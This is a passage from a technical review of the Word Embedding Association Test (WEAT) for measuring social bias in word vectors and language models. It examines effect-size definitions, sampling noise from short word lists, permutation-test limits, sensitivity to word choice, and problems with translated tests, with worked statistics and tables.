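In real models, both sets of words can also lean towards the same attribute. Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe (2024), in *ML-EAT*, report the similarities behind the scores of the ten original tests in GloVe vectors. Both young and old people's names are closer to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones. The 2017 score of 1.21 for this test therefore means only that young people's names lean further towards pleasant words, not that the vectors link old people's names with unpleasantness. In CLIP, a model that represents images and text in one vector space, both the male and the female set leaned strongly towards career, with separate effect sizes of 1.66 and 1.54, but the usual d between the two sets was only 0.46.

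When every target word has the same score, d is undefined, because the raw difference and the standard deviation are both zero. Schröder and colleagues call this highly problematic and argue that a bias score should then be zero. But by their definition it should be zero only if the shared score is also zero, since words that all lean towards male terms by 0.3 are all biased.

Exact ties between scores are rare, and near-ties cause more trouble in practice. Shrinking every score by the same factor leaves d unchanged, so a debiasing method can come arbitrarily close to removing an association without bringing d any closer to zero.

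### Job titles in DistilBERT and GPT

In an experiment with real models, Schröder and colleagues measured how strongly stereotypically male and female job titles lean towards male or female terms. They tested DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on two selections of titles. With fewer titles, the scores of the male and female groups were clearly separated. With more titles, the scores overlapped slightly, but d was higher. In GPT, the two groups had similar score distributions and d was low.

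An invented example with eight words in each set shows how this can happen. Suppose one word in X scores 0.80, the other seven score 0.01, and all eight words in Y score −0.01. The sets do not overlap, but the outlier inflates the standard deviation and d is only 0.61. Now suppose seven words in X score 0.3 and one scores −0.3, with the signs reversed in Y. Each set has a word on the wrong side, but d is 1.5. With m words in each set, completely separated sets can have any d from just above

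$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{2m-1}}$$

up to 2. For eight words, the lower limit is 0.52.

The DistilBERT result is a single comparison within one model, and the two selections also differ in size. It shows that a higher d does not always mean better separated groups, but not how often the two fail to match. Schröder and colleagues accept that a large gap in d, like the one between DistilBERT and GPT, can still reflect a real difference in bias. They recommend using d with its p-value to confirm that a bias exists, but not to measure how large it is.

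The 2022 draft makes a stronger case, but it does not hold up. With *footballer* and *bishop* against *hairdresser* and *sociologist*, d in BERT was 1.73. When *bishop* and *sociologist* are replaced with words that lean further in the stereotypical directions, the draft reports a d of almost exactly zero. With either formula for the standard deviation, d cannot be below 1 for two pairs of words whose scores do not overlap, so one of the reported figures must be wrong. The draft also states that the difference between the sets does not affect the size of d. That is true only when the words within each set all score the same. Otherwise, a larger difference with the same variation within the sets always gives a larger d.

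### Standardised and raw effects in statistics

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether to divide by a standard deviation. Baguley (2009), in *Standardized or simple effect size*, argues that raw differences are better for most purposes. Researchers standardise mainly to compare effects measured on different scales, but Baguley doubts that this works. The standard deviation depends on measurement precision, sample selection and study design, so each of these can change a standardised effect while the raw difference stays the same.

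One of Baguley's examples closely resembles models P and Q. Buchner and Mayr measured how much more slowly people respond to a sound they have just had to ignore. Older adults slowed by 86 milliseconds and younger adults by 53. Because the older adults' times varied more, their standardised effect was smaller, 0.58 against 0.83. Buchner and Mayr argued that this reversal had contributed to a supposed difference between young and old people. Baguley writes that, if they are right, standardising helped produce an influential but mistaken finding.

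Dividing is easiest to justify when the original units mean little. The University of Melbourne's *What is an effect size?* quotes the American Psychological Association as usually preferring raw measures if the units are "meaningful on a practical level", such as cigarettes smoked per day. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, notes that much research uses measurements specific to its own materials, and that standardised effects then help readers compare results. It also cites Grissom and Kim's advice to report both kinds where the raw units are familiar. Reporting both would at least show the disagreement over P and Q.

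Cosine similarity is closer to a study-specific measurement than to a standard unit like milliseconds, because its spread can differ widely between models. Ono and colleagues found that similarities between randomly sampled vectors had a standard deviation of 0.003 in GPT-2 and 0.211 in GloVe. A raw difference of 0.02 is therefore nearly seven standard deviations in GPT-2 but only about a tenth of one in GloVe. Ranking these two models by raw difference would make little sense, so comparing them requires some kind of unit-free score.

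WEAT d is not necessarily the right measure for comparing models. Adding a constant to every cosine similarity, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, leaves d unchanged, so it would fully correct for the difference if two models differed only in the zero point and unit of their cosine scales. But when Ono and colleagues adjusted GPT-2's vectors so that they varied equally in all directions, its d for European-American and African-American names fell from 1.24 to 0.57. A change of zero point or unit could not have caused this drop, so d also depends on other features of the vector space.

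Researchers can also standardise by a spread that doesn't come from the items they are testing. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) measured how far adding a vector to four language models' internal activity shifts their answers. On one risk-taking task, the typical shift was ten times as large in Qwen as in Ministral. The study therefore divided each shift by the standard deviation of the shifts that random vectors caused in the same model on the same task. This reduced the gap between the most and least responsive models from 9.8-fold to 1.9-fold. On two other measures, the gap fell from 7.1-fold to 2.9-fold and from 3.7-fold to 1.6-fold.

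The equivalent for an association test would be to divide the raw difference by the spread of association scores among random words. That would cancel the attribute distance, as d does, but choosing more uniform target words would no longer shrink the denominator. Researchers would still need to check this method for each test, because on a fourth measure in the risk-taking study, the shifts from random vectors were almost unrelated to the shifts under study, and the ratio between the two ranged from 8 in one model to 47 in another.

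## How the number of words limits what a score can show

A WEAT score comes from a short list of words, with between 6 and 32 per target set in the 2017 tests. The score has no sampling error if a researcher only wants to describe those words in one model. But a claim such as "this model links men with careers" is about male names and career words in general, so the score is an estimate from a small sample, and a different list would have given a different score. With eight words per set, as in four of the ten original tests, chance alone gives scores that average about 0.4 in absolute value, and a score of 1.2 in one model is statistically indistinguishable from 0.8 in another.

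### How large a score chance alone produces

Suppose a model has no association at all, so that the scores in both target sets come from the same bell curve. Since d is twice a correlation, it then follows the known distribution of a correlation under pure chance. Its average is zero, and its standard deviation is

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{N-1}}$$

where N is the total number of target words. For sixteen words this is 0.52. Halving it takes about four times as many words.

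The score that chance exceeds only 5% of the time, in either direction, is

$$d_{5\%} = \frac{2t}{\sqrt{t^2 + N - 2}}$$

Here t is the two-sided 5% critical value of Student's t distribution with N − 2 degrees of freedom, which is 2.145 for sixteen words. The table applies the formula to the list lengths in the 2017 paper. The average size is the average absolute value of d.

| Words per target set | Average size of d under chance | Two-sided 5% threshold | Chance of a score beyond ±0.8 |
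|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.49 | 1.15 | 20% |
| 8 | 0.42 | 0.99 | 12% |
| 16 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 2% |
| 25 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.4% |
| 32 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.1% |

These figures use the population standard deviation. The sample formula lowers the thresholds slightly, by 3% for eight words per set. The bell-curve assumption also seems to matter little. For the mathematics-and-arts test, the formula gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.015, close to the 0.018 from Caliskan and colleagues' permutation test.

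All ten of the 2017 scores are above the threshold for their list length, so the original finding that these associations exist still holds. But a d of 0.8, which Cohen labels "large", is weaker evidence of an association when the lists are short. With 32 words per set, it is strong evidence. With eight words per set, about one test in eight reaches 0.8 even when no association exists, and with six, one in five does.

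Some published comparisons involve only scores within this range. In the debiasing comparison by Pérez-Peralta and colleagues, the untreated BERT averaged 0.244. If their mathematics and arts lists had eight words per set, as in the original test, that is less than the 0.42 that chance alone produces on average. The highest untreated score, 0.704, is still below 0.99. It is hard to tell whether a method reduced an association when there is so little evidence that the untreated model had one.

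The same arithmetic applies to the single-word score that Chuthamsatid and colleagues used, except that the attribute words make up the sample. With eight attribute words on each side, chance alone would put about 12,500 of 100,000 words beyond ±0.8. Counts of words with "large" associations therefore need to be compared with the count expected by chance.

### What the permutation test covers

The permutation test reshuffles the target words within one model, keeping the vectors and attribute words fixed. A small p-value means that, for those vectors and attribute words, the actual division of the target words gives a larger difference than most other divisions would.

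With three words per set, there are only twenty ways to split the words between the two sets, so the one-sided p-value cannot fall below 0.05 if the actual split is included in the count. A high p-value is also weak evidence that a model is unbiased. Schröder and colleagues note that WEAT can confirm a stereotype but cannot prove that there is none. A test with eight words per set has only about a one-in-three chance of reaching two-sided significance, even if very long lists would give a score of 0.8.

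The test's one-sided design also causes confusion. *Global Voices, Local Biases* (2023), a study of stereotypes in many languages, treats a p-value above 0.95 with a negative d as a significant association in the opposite direction. That is reasonable if the researcher predicted that direction beforehand. If either direction counts as a finding, the chance of a false positive is 5% in each direction, or 10% in total.

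*Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) also treats the p-value as a measure of the stereotype, with 0 for perfect separation of the two sets and 0.5 for none. But when the word lists stay the same, d almost completely determines p, so p adds very little. The p-value also changes little among strong associations. With eight words per set, it stays below 0.001 when d drops from 1.8 to 1.5. It also depends on the length of the lists. A d of 0.8 gives a one-sided p of 0.06 with eight words per set and 0.0005 with 32.

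The test also assumes that the target words would be interchangeable if there were no association. This assumption can fail when two groups of vectors differ in some respect other than the one under study. *Accurate and Efficient Statistical Testing for Word Semantic Breadth* (2026) used a permutation test for a different purpose, to compare how widely the vectors of two words spread out. Aligning the two groups of vectors before shuffling made that test better calibrated.

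WEAT does not account for uncertainty from the training text. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that an association between two words is more likely to be spurious if the words rarely occurred together in training, and that the vectors alone do not show how often they did. For this reason, they call WEAT's notion of statistical significance "disingenuous". That seems too harsh if a researcher only wants to know whether the vectors contain an association, whatever its origin, but it is a fair objection if the researcher uses the vectors to draw conclusions about a body of text or the people who wrote it.

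*The Geometry of Culture* (2018) describes a way to measure this uncertainty. The researcher draws a new corpus of the same size from the original, with replacement, and trains new vectors on it. Twenty repetitions give a 90% interval, which runs from the second-smallest to the second-largest result. Rare words, and words that occur in very different contexts, vary more in position between repetitions, so their intervals are wider. Because each repetition requires training a new model, the method suits small static embeddings much better than large language models.

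A study can at least state what its tests hold fixed. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) explains that its permutation tests keep the vectors fixed, and that its standard errors cover variation across words, classes, pairs or items but not across the images or the typography. For two of its measures, it estimates the standard error by recomputing the score on 1,000 random subsets of 80% of the words and rescaling the spread of the results. WEAT studies could easily resample their target words in the same way.

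Each of these p-values comes from a permutation test that uses only one model's scores. Running the test on two models checks each one for an association but doesn't compare them.

### Two models that score 1.2 and 0.8

Suppose two models take the same test, with eight words per target set, and one scores 1.2 and the other 0.8. The scores correspond to correlations of 0.6 and 0.4. Fisher's transformation gives an approximate interval for each:

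$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

The transformed value z has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{N-3}$, which is 0.277 for sixteen words. The endpoints of the interval for d are z plus and minus 1.96 standard errors, each converted back to a correlation and then doubled.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| d | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Transformed value z | 0.693 | 0.424 |
| 95% interval for d | 0.30 to 1.69 | −0.24 to 1.49 |
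| Two-sided p-value | 0.014 | 0.125 |

Fisher derived the standard error for two normally distributed variables, whereas here one variable is a label for X or Y. This makes the intervals for strong associations too wide, but only by a small fraction of their width.

The two z values do not differ significantly, so the separate p-values are not good evidence that only the first model is biased. The difference between the z values is 0.27, with a standard error of 0.39 if we treat the models as independent, which gives a p-value of about 0.49. Two models with the same underlying association would differ by at least this much about half the time.

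This mistake is common throughout statistics. In *the difference* (2005), the statistician Andrew Gelman gives the example of two experiments that estimate effects of 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first is significant and the second is not, yet the difference of 15 has a standard error of 14.1 and could easily be due to chance. A later post, *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), makes the same point with p-values that look much further apart. If two identical experiments give p-values of 0.2 and 0.005, most researchers would see no evidence in the first and strong evidence in the second, but the results differ by only about 1.1 standard errors.

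Each target set would need about 55 words for the gap between 1.2 and 0.8 to reach significance. Even then, a study of two models that truly differ by this much would detect the difference only half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 110 words per set, and few published lists are close to that long.

Researchers usually test both models on the same words, so the two scores are not independent. A name that leans strongly towards careers in one model probably does so in the other too. The scores therefore share some sampling error, which cancels when they are compared, so fewer than 55 words may be enough. How many fewer depends on how closely the two models' scores for individual words agree, which readers cannot calculate from two published values of d.

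Manoj and colleagues rank synthetic Hindi text, at 1.14, as less biased than web documents, at 1.43. The same calculation, with 20 words in each target set and the two sets of vectors again treated as independent, gives a p-value of about 0.28 for that difference. The ranking may well be right, but the two scores are weak evidence for it.

### Whether averaging creates false confidence

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak argue that WEAT's p-values are misleading even within one model, because the test works on association scores, which are already averages. In their view, averaging discards information about how many similarities went into each score. It also hides variation, and so tends to "manufacture false confidence".

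Their evidence is the simulation with eight words in each set and no real association. They picked the sample with a d of 1.27 because it was unusual, with a permutation p-value of 0.0086. They plotted its 256 individual similarities and saw no pattern apart from a few outliers. They then generated 10,000 new samples and reported that about 38% had a d at least as extreme as 1.27.

That figure, which would make WEAT close to useless for lists of this length, cannot be right. The axis of their plot of the 10,000 scores runs to 5, but d cannot exceed 2 with sets of equal size. The association scores in this simulation are independent draws from a bell curve, so the chance distribution described above is exact. It gives a probability of about 0.8% for a d beyond ±1.27, which agrees with the permutation p-value of 0.0086 for the sample they picked. The same 10,000 samples gave a p-value of 0.01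 for the undivided difference, which should be close to the p-value for d.

The most likely explanation is an error in how the simulation computed d. Scores spread about 2.8 times too widely, a factor equal to the square root of eight, would produce both the 38% and an axis that reaches 5. Leaving out one average over eight words could cause that extra spread, but this is only an inference from the published figures.

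The highlighted sample is also weaker evidence against the test than it appears. A p-value of 0.0086 means that about one sample in 116 will look this extreme by chance, so anyone who searches through enough simulated samples will probably find one, even when the test is working correctly.

Their comparison with tests on the raw similarities has a similar weakness. They compared X and Y on each attribute set separately and got p-values of 0.02 for A and 0.22 for B. They describe the 0.02 as more than ten times the permutation result, but it is only about twice the 0.0086 and 0.011 they report. Also, WEAT measures the A difference minus the B difference, so each of these tests covers only half of it.

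A test that uses all 256 similarities together gives nearly the same answer as WEAT. The similarities have a standard deviation of 0.08, and the raw difference combines four averages of 64 similarities each, so its standard error is

$$0.08 \times \sqrt{\frac{4}{64}} = 0.02$$

After averaging, there are eight scores in each set with a standard deviation of 0.04, and the standard error is

$$0.04 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{8}} = 0.02$$

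Averaging makes the values less variable but leaves fewer of them, and the two effects cancel exactly. The highlighted sample's raw difference of about 0.049 is 2.4 standard errors with or without averaging, with a p-value of about 0.015. When the similarities are independent of each other, as in this simulation, averaging does not overstate the evidence that an association exists. It does make d larger by shrinking its denominator, so the warning against reading a large d as a large difference still stands.

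The independence assumption does not hold for real words, so their criticism is stronger here. Every target word in a test is scored against the same attribute words. If *boss* is unusually close to male names, for reasons that have little to do with careers, it raises the score of every male name. Reshuffling the names cannot reveal this, because *boss* stays in the attribute list in every split.

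Suppose each attribute word leans towards X or Y, and these leans vary with a standard deviation of 0.04 among the words that could have been on the list. With eight attribute words on each side, the choice of attributes adds another standard error of 0.02. The combined standard error is 0.028, so the raw difference of 0.049 is now only 1.7 standard errors from zero. This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.08, whereas the permutation test would still give about 0.01.

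### Attribute words as a second sample

In 1973, the psycholinguist Herbert Clark called this problem the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells a thought experiment that Clark took from Coleman. Two experimenters disagree about whether people score higher on some measure with nouns or with verbs. Each draws a random list of nouns and a random list of verbs, tests a group of participants, and finds a statistically significant result in favour of their own view. Both results can be correct for the words on those lists, but they don't support a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general, because the tests only allowed for differences between participants, not between words.

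WEAT has the same flaw, but its two samples are target words and attribute words, with no participants. Its test accounts for variation among the target words only.

The omission can matter even when individual words seem to make little difference. Wolsiefer, Westfall and Judd (2016), in *Modeling stimulus variation in three common implicit attitude tasks*, analysed data from the IAT and two similar tests on race, politics and self-esteem, with an average of 3,206 participants per dataset. They compared the usual analysis, which treats the words and faces as fixed, with one that treats them as a sample. The usual test statistics were about 60% too large on average (95% confidence interval 11% to 109%). In the IAT, differences between stimuli in the effect of interest made up at most 0.04% of the total variance. These differences still distorted the results because most of the tasks used only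 10 to 28 stimuli, which thousands of participants could not make up for.

The 60% does not carry over to WEAT, since it depends on the number of stimuli and how much they vary. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with linguistic materials and found that, in extreme cases, tests that allow for only one source of variation gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) found substantial biases from ignoring variation among either participants or stimuli, and recommends statistical models that include both. For research on language models, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) similarly recommends treating test items as a source of random variation alongside repeated sessions with the model.

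Sampling theory can apply to WEAT words even though researchers do not choose them at random. Wolsiefer and colleagues make the same argument for psychology, where stimuli, like participants, are usually a convenience sample. Treating the stimuli as random lets a researcher generalise to other lists that someone might have put together in a similar way. For WEAT, this generalisation matters when another team repeats a test with its own words.

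Whether to treat attribute words as a fixed list or as a sample from a larger set depends on the claim. A list of *he*, *him*, *man* and a few similar words covers much of what a researcher means by common male terms, so it may be reasonable to treat it as fixed. That is harder to justify for lists of pleasant and unpleasant words, where eight or 25 words represent thousands.

For broad categories like these, adding target words helps only up to a point. In the example above, the attribute words contribute a standard error of 0.02 however many names are in the target sets. Raising the number of attribute words from 8 to 25 on each side would cut that to 0.011. The estimate of 55 target words for telling 1.2 from 0.8 treats the attribute words as fixed, so it applies only to comparisons that use the same attribute list.

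## How the choice of words changes the result

The career list in the 2017 paper has eight words: *executive*, *management*, *professional*, *corporation*, *salary*, *office*, *business* and *career*. They mostly describe office work, and another researcher might have included *job*, *trade* or *factory*. With 20 plausible words, there are 125,970 possible lists of eight. Replacing one attribute word with another often reverses the direction of a single target word's score. Scores from full lists are steadier because they average over many words. But a new list can still shift two systems' scores by different amounts, which matters most when comparing them.

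### From single words to full lists

The clearest reversals come from tests with one word in each set, such as Ethayarajh and colleagues' comparisons of *door* with *curtain* and *dog* with *cat*. The table shows their results for each comparison with all three pairs of gender words. A positive raw difference means the first target word leans further towards the male term than the second does.

| Target words | Attribute words | Raw difference |
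|---|---|---|
| Door / curtain | Masculine / feminine | 0.021 |
| | Boyish / girlish | 0.042 |
| | Man / woman | −0.071 |
| | Average of the three | −0.003 |
| Dog / cat | Masculine / feminine | 0.063 |
| | Actor / actress | 0.075 |
| | Manly / womanly | −0.001 |
| | Average of the three | 0.046 |

Ethayarajh and colleagues chose the attribute words to produce contradictions, so the table does not show how common reversals are. They also call the result for *girlish* and *boyish* inconclusive, but only because they entered the female word first in a one-sided test. In the order shown here, the result would count as evidence that *door* is more male.

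When each side has several attribute words, the raw difference is the average over the individual pairs. For *dog* and *cat*, averaging all three pairs gives 0.046, and the reversal disappears. For *door* and *curtain*, the pairs' differences almost cancel out, so the direction depends on which pairs the researcher includes.

Single-word tests therefore show that two reasonable pairs of gender words can measure different things, but not that two lists of eight pairs would disagree. Replacing one pair in a list of eight changes the average by only an eighth of the difference between the old and new pairs. For example, replacing *man* and *woman* with *boyish* and *girlish* would change the result for *door* and *curtain* by 0.014.

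Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, measured how often reversals happen with standard word lists. Using vectors trained on Google News, they scored the association of 320 job titles with ten common gender pairs, one pair at a time. The pairs included *she* and *he*, *woman* and *man*, and *mother* and *father*. They checked whether each job title still leaned toward the same gender after a change of wording. Their measure of agreement, kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

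| What changes | Agreement on direction (kappa) |
|---|---|
| The gender pair | 0.45 |
| Capital first letters in the gender pair | 0.42 |
| Job title in the plural | 0.46 |
| Capital first letter in the job title | 0.58 |
| Job title entirely in capitals | 0.29 |
| The formula, with the same gender pair | 0.83 |

Only about a quarter of the job titles leaned the same way with all ten gender pairs. With *she* and *he*, *surgeon* leaned male and *surgeons* leaned female. The last row compares the association score with an alternative formula from Ethayarajh and colleagues. The choice of formula mattered less than the choice of gender pair. Zhang and colleagues found that replacing *man* and *woman* with *king* and *queen* reversed the direction of 91 of the 320 titles, although Ethayarajh and colleagues had expected their formula to be robust to this change.

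Some of these reversals involve job titles with scores near zero, where a tiny change is enough to reverse them. But Zhang and colleagues report that changing the gender pair moved a title's score by at least one standard deviation of common words' scores in 69% of cases. That share is surprisingly high, since two unrelated scores with this spread would differ by that much only 48% of the time. Either the scores of job titles vary more than those of common words, or the researchers didn't count changes the way they describe.

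Reversals are common because the gender pairs point in different directions in the vector space, where each pair's direction runs from the male word to the female word. The average cosine between the directions of the ten pairs is 0.5, which is very high for word vectors but still corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. A word vector pointing in a random direction will lean towards opposite genders on two pairs at that angle a third of the time. That would give a kappa of 0.33, somewhat below the measured 0.45.

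The same reasoning gives an estimate for full lists. If the directions within and between two lists of m pairs all have an average cosine of c, and the same length, the cosine between the two lists' average directions is

$$\frac{mc}{1+(m-1)c}$$

For eight pairs and c = 0.5, the cosine is 0.89, and the two lists disagree on the direction of about 15% of random words, mostly words that lean only weakly. For a looser concept with c = 0.2, the cosine is 0.67 and the lists disagree on 27%. Long lists of clear gender words should therefore be fairly interchangeable, but lists of pleasant and unpleasant words may be less so.

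An obvious choice of words can be a poor one. Zhang and colleagues tested whether each of ten gender pairs could be used to identify the sex of 26 animal words, such as *lioness* and *rooster*. The association score with *she* and *he* had a kappa of 0.54. The score with *female* and *male*, arguably the most literal definition of gender, had the lowest kappa, at 0.08.

Recent studies of other bias scores also find that the effect of word choice varies. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) tested language models that predict hidden words, first with 94 gender pairs and then with seven common ones. With the smaller set, the scores fell and a couple of results lost significance, but the study judged the overall sensitivity slight. Changing the sentence around the words mattered much more. *Textual Entailment is not a Better Bias Metric than Token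 Probability* (2025) found that scores based on word probabilities depend heavily on which contrasting identity a sentence names. It links some extreme scores to *cis*, which the models had probably seen less often in training than *straight*, *heterosexual* or *cisgender*.

### Lists taken from earlier studies

Researchers often reuse word lists. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) gathered 178 lists from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. Seven of those papers reused lists from earlier bias research, and six borrowed from psychology and other social sciences.

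Some word lists are unsuitable for measuring bias in any text collection. One for domestic work contains *mom* and *mum*, so a test of whether female terms are closer to domestic work would partly compare female terms with themselves. Two lists of 20 surnames, one for Black and one for White Americans, share 19 names, so any difference between them comes from *Howard* on one list and *Nelson* on the other.

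Antoniak and Mimno then tested how much the choice of list affects a comparison between text collections. They trained word vectors on reader reviews of romance novels (about 25 million words) and of history and biography books (about 14 million), and repeated the training on 20 resampled versions of each collection. To find out whether reviewers portray women more negatively in one genre than in the other, they measured how similar six published lists of female words were to the average vector of the unpleasant words from the 2017 paper.

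The results from the six lists were consistent for romance reviews but varied widely for history and biography. Some lists showed no significant difference between the genres, while others showed a much larger difference. A researcher could therefore reach different conclusions about the same reviews by choosing a different published list.

The experiment probably overstates the problem for WEAT, because it measures similarity to unpleasant words without male terms or pleasant words for comparison. Some of the lists also define women better than others. One consists of stereotypically female jobs, such as *nanny*, *nurse* and *receptionist*, and another includes *nun*, *witch* and *heroine*. A fairer test would use only lists built from words like *woman*, *she* and *daughter*.

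Antoniak and Mimno also found that shuffling the pairings of male and female words can change the measured bias. This applies to methods that use word pairs, but not to WEAT, which averages over each list.

van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, rebuilt the study from its description because the original code was not public. They again found large variation between the six female lists. They could not reproduce the vocabulary sizes, and counted 228,318 different words in the Wikipedia collection where the original paper reports 546,828. The mismatch did not change the main results.

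Antoniak and Mimno reported that a single direction in the vector space captures the differences between two word lists less well when the lists are similar in meaning. In Wikipedia text, the correlation for artificially generated lists was −0.67. Van der Togt and colleagues found the same pattern in Wikipedia and New York Times text, but it was almost absent or slightly reversed in both sets of book reviews. A separate measure of how far apart the lists are showed the pattern in all four collections. The reproduction used the same lists and texts, so it confirms the calculations but does not show how much the results would vary with other lists.

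### Words missing from one collection

When a researcher compares two text collections, one may lack some of the listed words, as happened with rare African-American names in the 2017 study. Antoniak and Mimno reprint a longer list from a later study, and its first 50 names include all 32 that Caliskan and colleagues kept. The other 18 include *Lerone*, *Rashaun*, *Lashandra* and *Tashika*.

If those 18 are the names that Caliskan and colleagues dropped, the share of women's names on the list fell from 50% to 41%, because 12 of the 18 are women's. The remaining names are also the more common ones, and word frequency can itself affect a score. A smaller text collection would probably lack even more of the names.

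Spliethöver and Wachsmuth (2021), in *Bias Silhouette Analysis*, simulated missing words by calculating WEAT d on random subsets of word lists merged from several studies. They added words step by step until they reached the full lists, and repeated this 100 times in GloVe and in Numberbatch, word vectors whose developer had deliberately reduced their stereotypes. They varied only one type of list at a time, either the words for social groups or the words for the associated concepts.

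A robustness score summarises the variation. It is 1 if every subset gives the same d and 0 if the results cover the whole range from −2 to 2. The table shows these scores as the average gap between the highest and lowest d at a given list length.

| Words that vary | Range of d in GloVe | Range of d in Numberbatch |
|---|---|---|
| Names for ethnic groups | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Gender terms and names | 0.2 | 1.0 |
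| Terms for religious groups | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Sentiment words, ethnicity test | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Professions, gender test | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Sentiment words, religion test | 0.1 | 0.3 |

These ranges span the lowest and highest of 100 draws and include very short lists, so a typical subset is much closer to the average. If the draws follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about a fifth of the range, or 0.24 for religious terms in GloVe. The lowest WEAT score in the paper's table is 0.67. The text describes WEAT as less robust than this, with scores as low as 0.57, but the table lists that figure under another metric.

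WEAT was less stable in Numberbatch than in GloVe for all six kinds of words, even though both models had the same words available. The difference was largest for gender terms, where the average range was five times as wide in Numberbatch. A few missing gender terms could therefore have little effect in GloVe but a large effect in Numberbatch. Spliethöver and Wachsmuth suggest that the training algorithm may play a part, but could not identify a single cause.

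Keeping the lists identical meant removing every word that either model lacked. This is reasonable for two models, but it makes a model's score depend on the other models in the comparison. If a third model lacks any of the remaining words, the lists get shorter and the scores of the first two can change.

### Meanings that differ between collections

A word can also appear in both collections but represent different things in each. Antoniak and Mimno calculated a gender direction from ten male–female pairs in New York Times articles from April to June 2016. The words at the male end included *his* and *himself*, but also *baseball*, *pitching* and *Syndergaard*, a baseball player's surname. In that collection, male terms partly represent sports reporting. A comparison with Wikipedia could therefore reflect how much each collection covers baseball, even if the gender terms are identical.

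Preparing the text can cause similar problems. Antoniak and Mimno converted all their text to lower case because published lists use capitals inconsistently. Lowercasing merges the name *Jasmine* with the flower and *Ebony* with the wood, and both names are in the 2017 list.

Translation makes it harder still to keep the meaning of a list constant. Lauscher and Glavaš (2019), in *Are We Consistently Biased?*, machine-translated the WEAT lists into German, Spanish, Italian, Russian, Croatian and Turkish, and had native speakers correct the results. Where a word has male and female forms, such as *Freund* and *Freundin* in German, they included both to avoid inflating the gender association.

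Lauscher and Glavaš kept a test if the vectors covered more than 20% of the words in each of its lists. An eight-word list could therefore shrink to two words and still pass. With two words in each target set and no real association, chance alone gives scores with a standard deviation of 1.15.

Grammatical gender can distort a test even when every translation is correct. In Spanish, the words for science, physics, chemistry and astronomy are feminine, so they regularly occur with feminine articles and adjectives. A list of them may lean female for reasons unrelated to stereotypes about scientists. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) criticises an existing Spanish version of WEAT for this kind of imbalance, and for unidiomatic terms such as *arma de fuego* for firearms. To remedy the imbalance, it often replaced abstract nouns with adjectives that have both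 male and female forms.

*Global Voices, Local Biases* extended the test to 24 languages but kept only six of the ten original tests. It left out the three that use European-American and African-American names, because this contrast has little relevance in many other languages. It also left out the one on young and old people's names. Native speakers corrected the machine translations and added five words to each category. The Danish annotator, for example, added *chamomile* and *rose hip* to the flowers.

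Human translations gave larger effect sizes than machine translations more often than not, and on all six tests in Korean. The researchers take this as a sign that human translations measure bias more fully. But a larger score is more accurate only if the true association is at least that large, and its true size is unknown. In German, a gender association was significant with Google Translate's lists but not with the human translations, to which the researchers had also added the gendered forms and language-specific words. They did not separate the effects of these changes.

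The Thai results show that a translated test can be difficult to interpret. For flowers and insects, d was 1.06 in a multilingual model and −0.63 in a Thai-only model. The negative score suggests that the Thai-only model associates insects with pleasantness more strongly than it does flowers. The researchers favour this result and note that some insects are delicacies in Thailand. However, they offered this explanation after seeing the scores, and their Thai annotator did not associate eating insects with either liking or disliking them. If the explanation is right, the Thai test measures a local custom rather than the near-universal preference measured by the English test.

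### Whether a shared list makes comparisons fair

Within one language, using the same words for every system allows a fair comparison if a change of list would shift every score by about the same amount. Suppose one list gives two collections scores of 1.2 and 0.8. If another list gives them 0.9 and 0.5, the first collection ranks higher either way. If the other list instead gives them 0.7 and 1.0, the ranking depends on the list, even though both collections were tested with the same words each time.

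Several of the results above are closer to the second case. In the book reviews, the gap between genres depended on which female list the researchers used, even though they used the same list for both genres each time. Van der Togt and colleagues also looked at two contrasts intended to capture race, one based on names and the other on social roles. A single direction captured each contrast better in some collections than in others, and some collections lacked the words altogether.

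The differences between the models that Spliethöver and Wachsmuth compared were also smaller than many of the ranges in their table. The average gap in WEAT d between GloVe and Numberbatch was about 0.2 to 0.4, depending on the test. Even with a shared word list, the test may be more reliable in one model than in the other.

Large differences between systems may still remain when the wording changes. *BiAxisBias* (2026) asked language models whether they agreed with a set of statements, using five equivalent versions of the question. The answer changed at least once for 274 of 1,600 combinations of model and statement, or 17%, but the models' overall ranking did not change completely. The study varied questions rather than word lists, so the 17% figure does not apply directly to WEAT.

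Instead of using a shared list, researchers can tailor one to each collection. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) describes a method in which a language model proposes words, the researchers check how often each occurs in the collection, and people validate a selection. This reduces the problem of missing words and favours terms that the collection uses. But two collections then get different lists, so a difference in their scores could come from the lists alone.

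Antoniak and Mimno recommend testing several word lists, especially for comparisons between datasets. Du, Fang and Nguyen, in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, test bias measures partly for consistency across words, and *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) resamples its lists for every year it studies. Manoj and colleagues, by contrast, used one set of hand-picked lists and concluded that synthetic Hindi text was less biased than web documents. Repeating their comparison with a few other reasonable lists would show whether the ranking depends on those words.

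## How word frequency, training settings and vector geometry change the score

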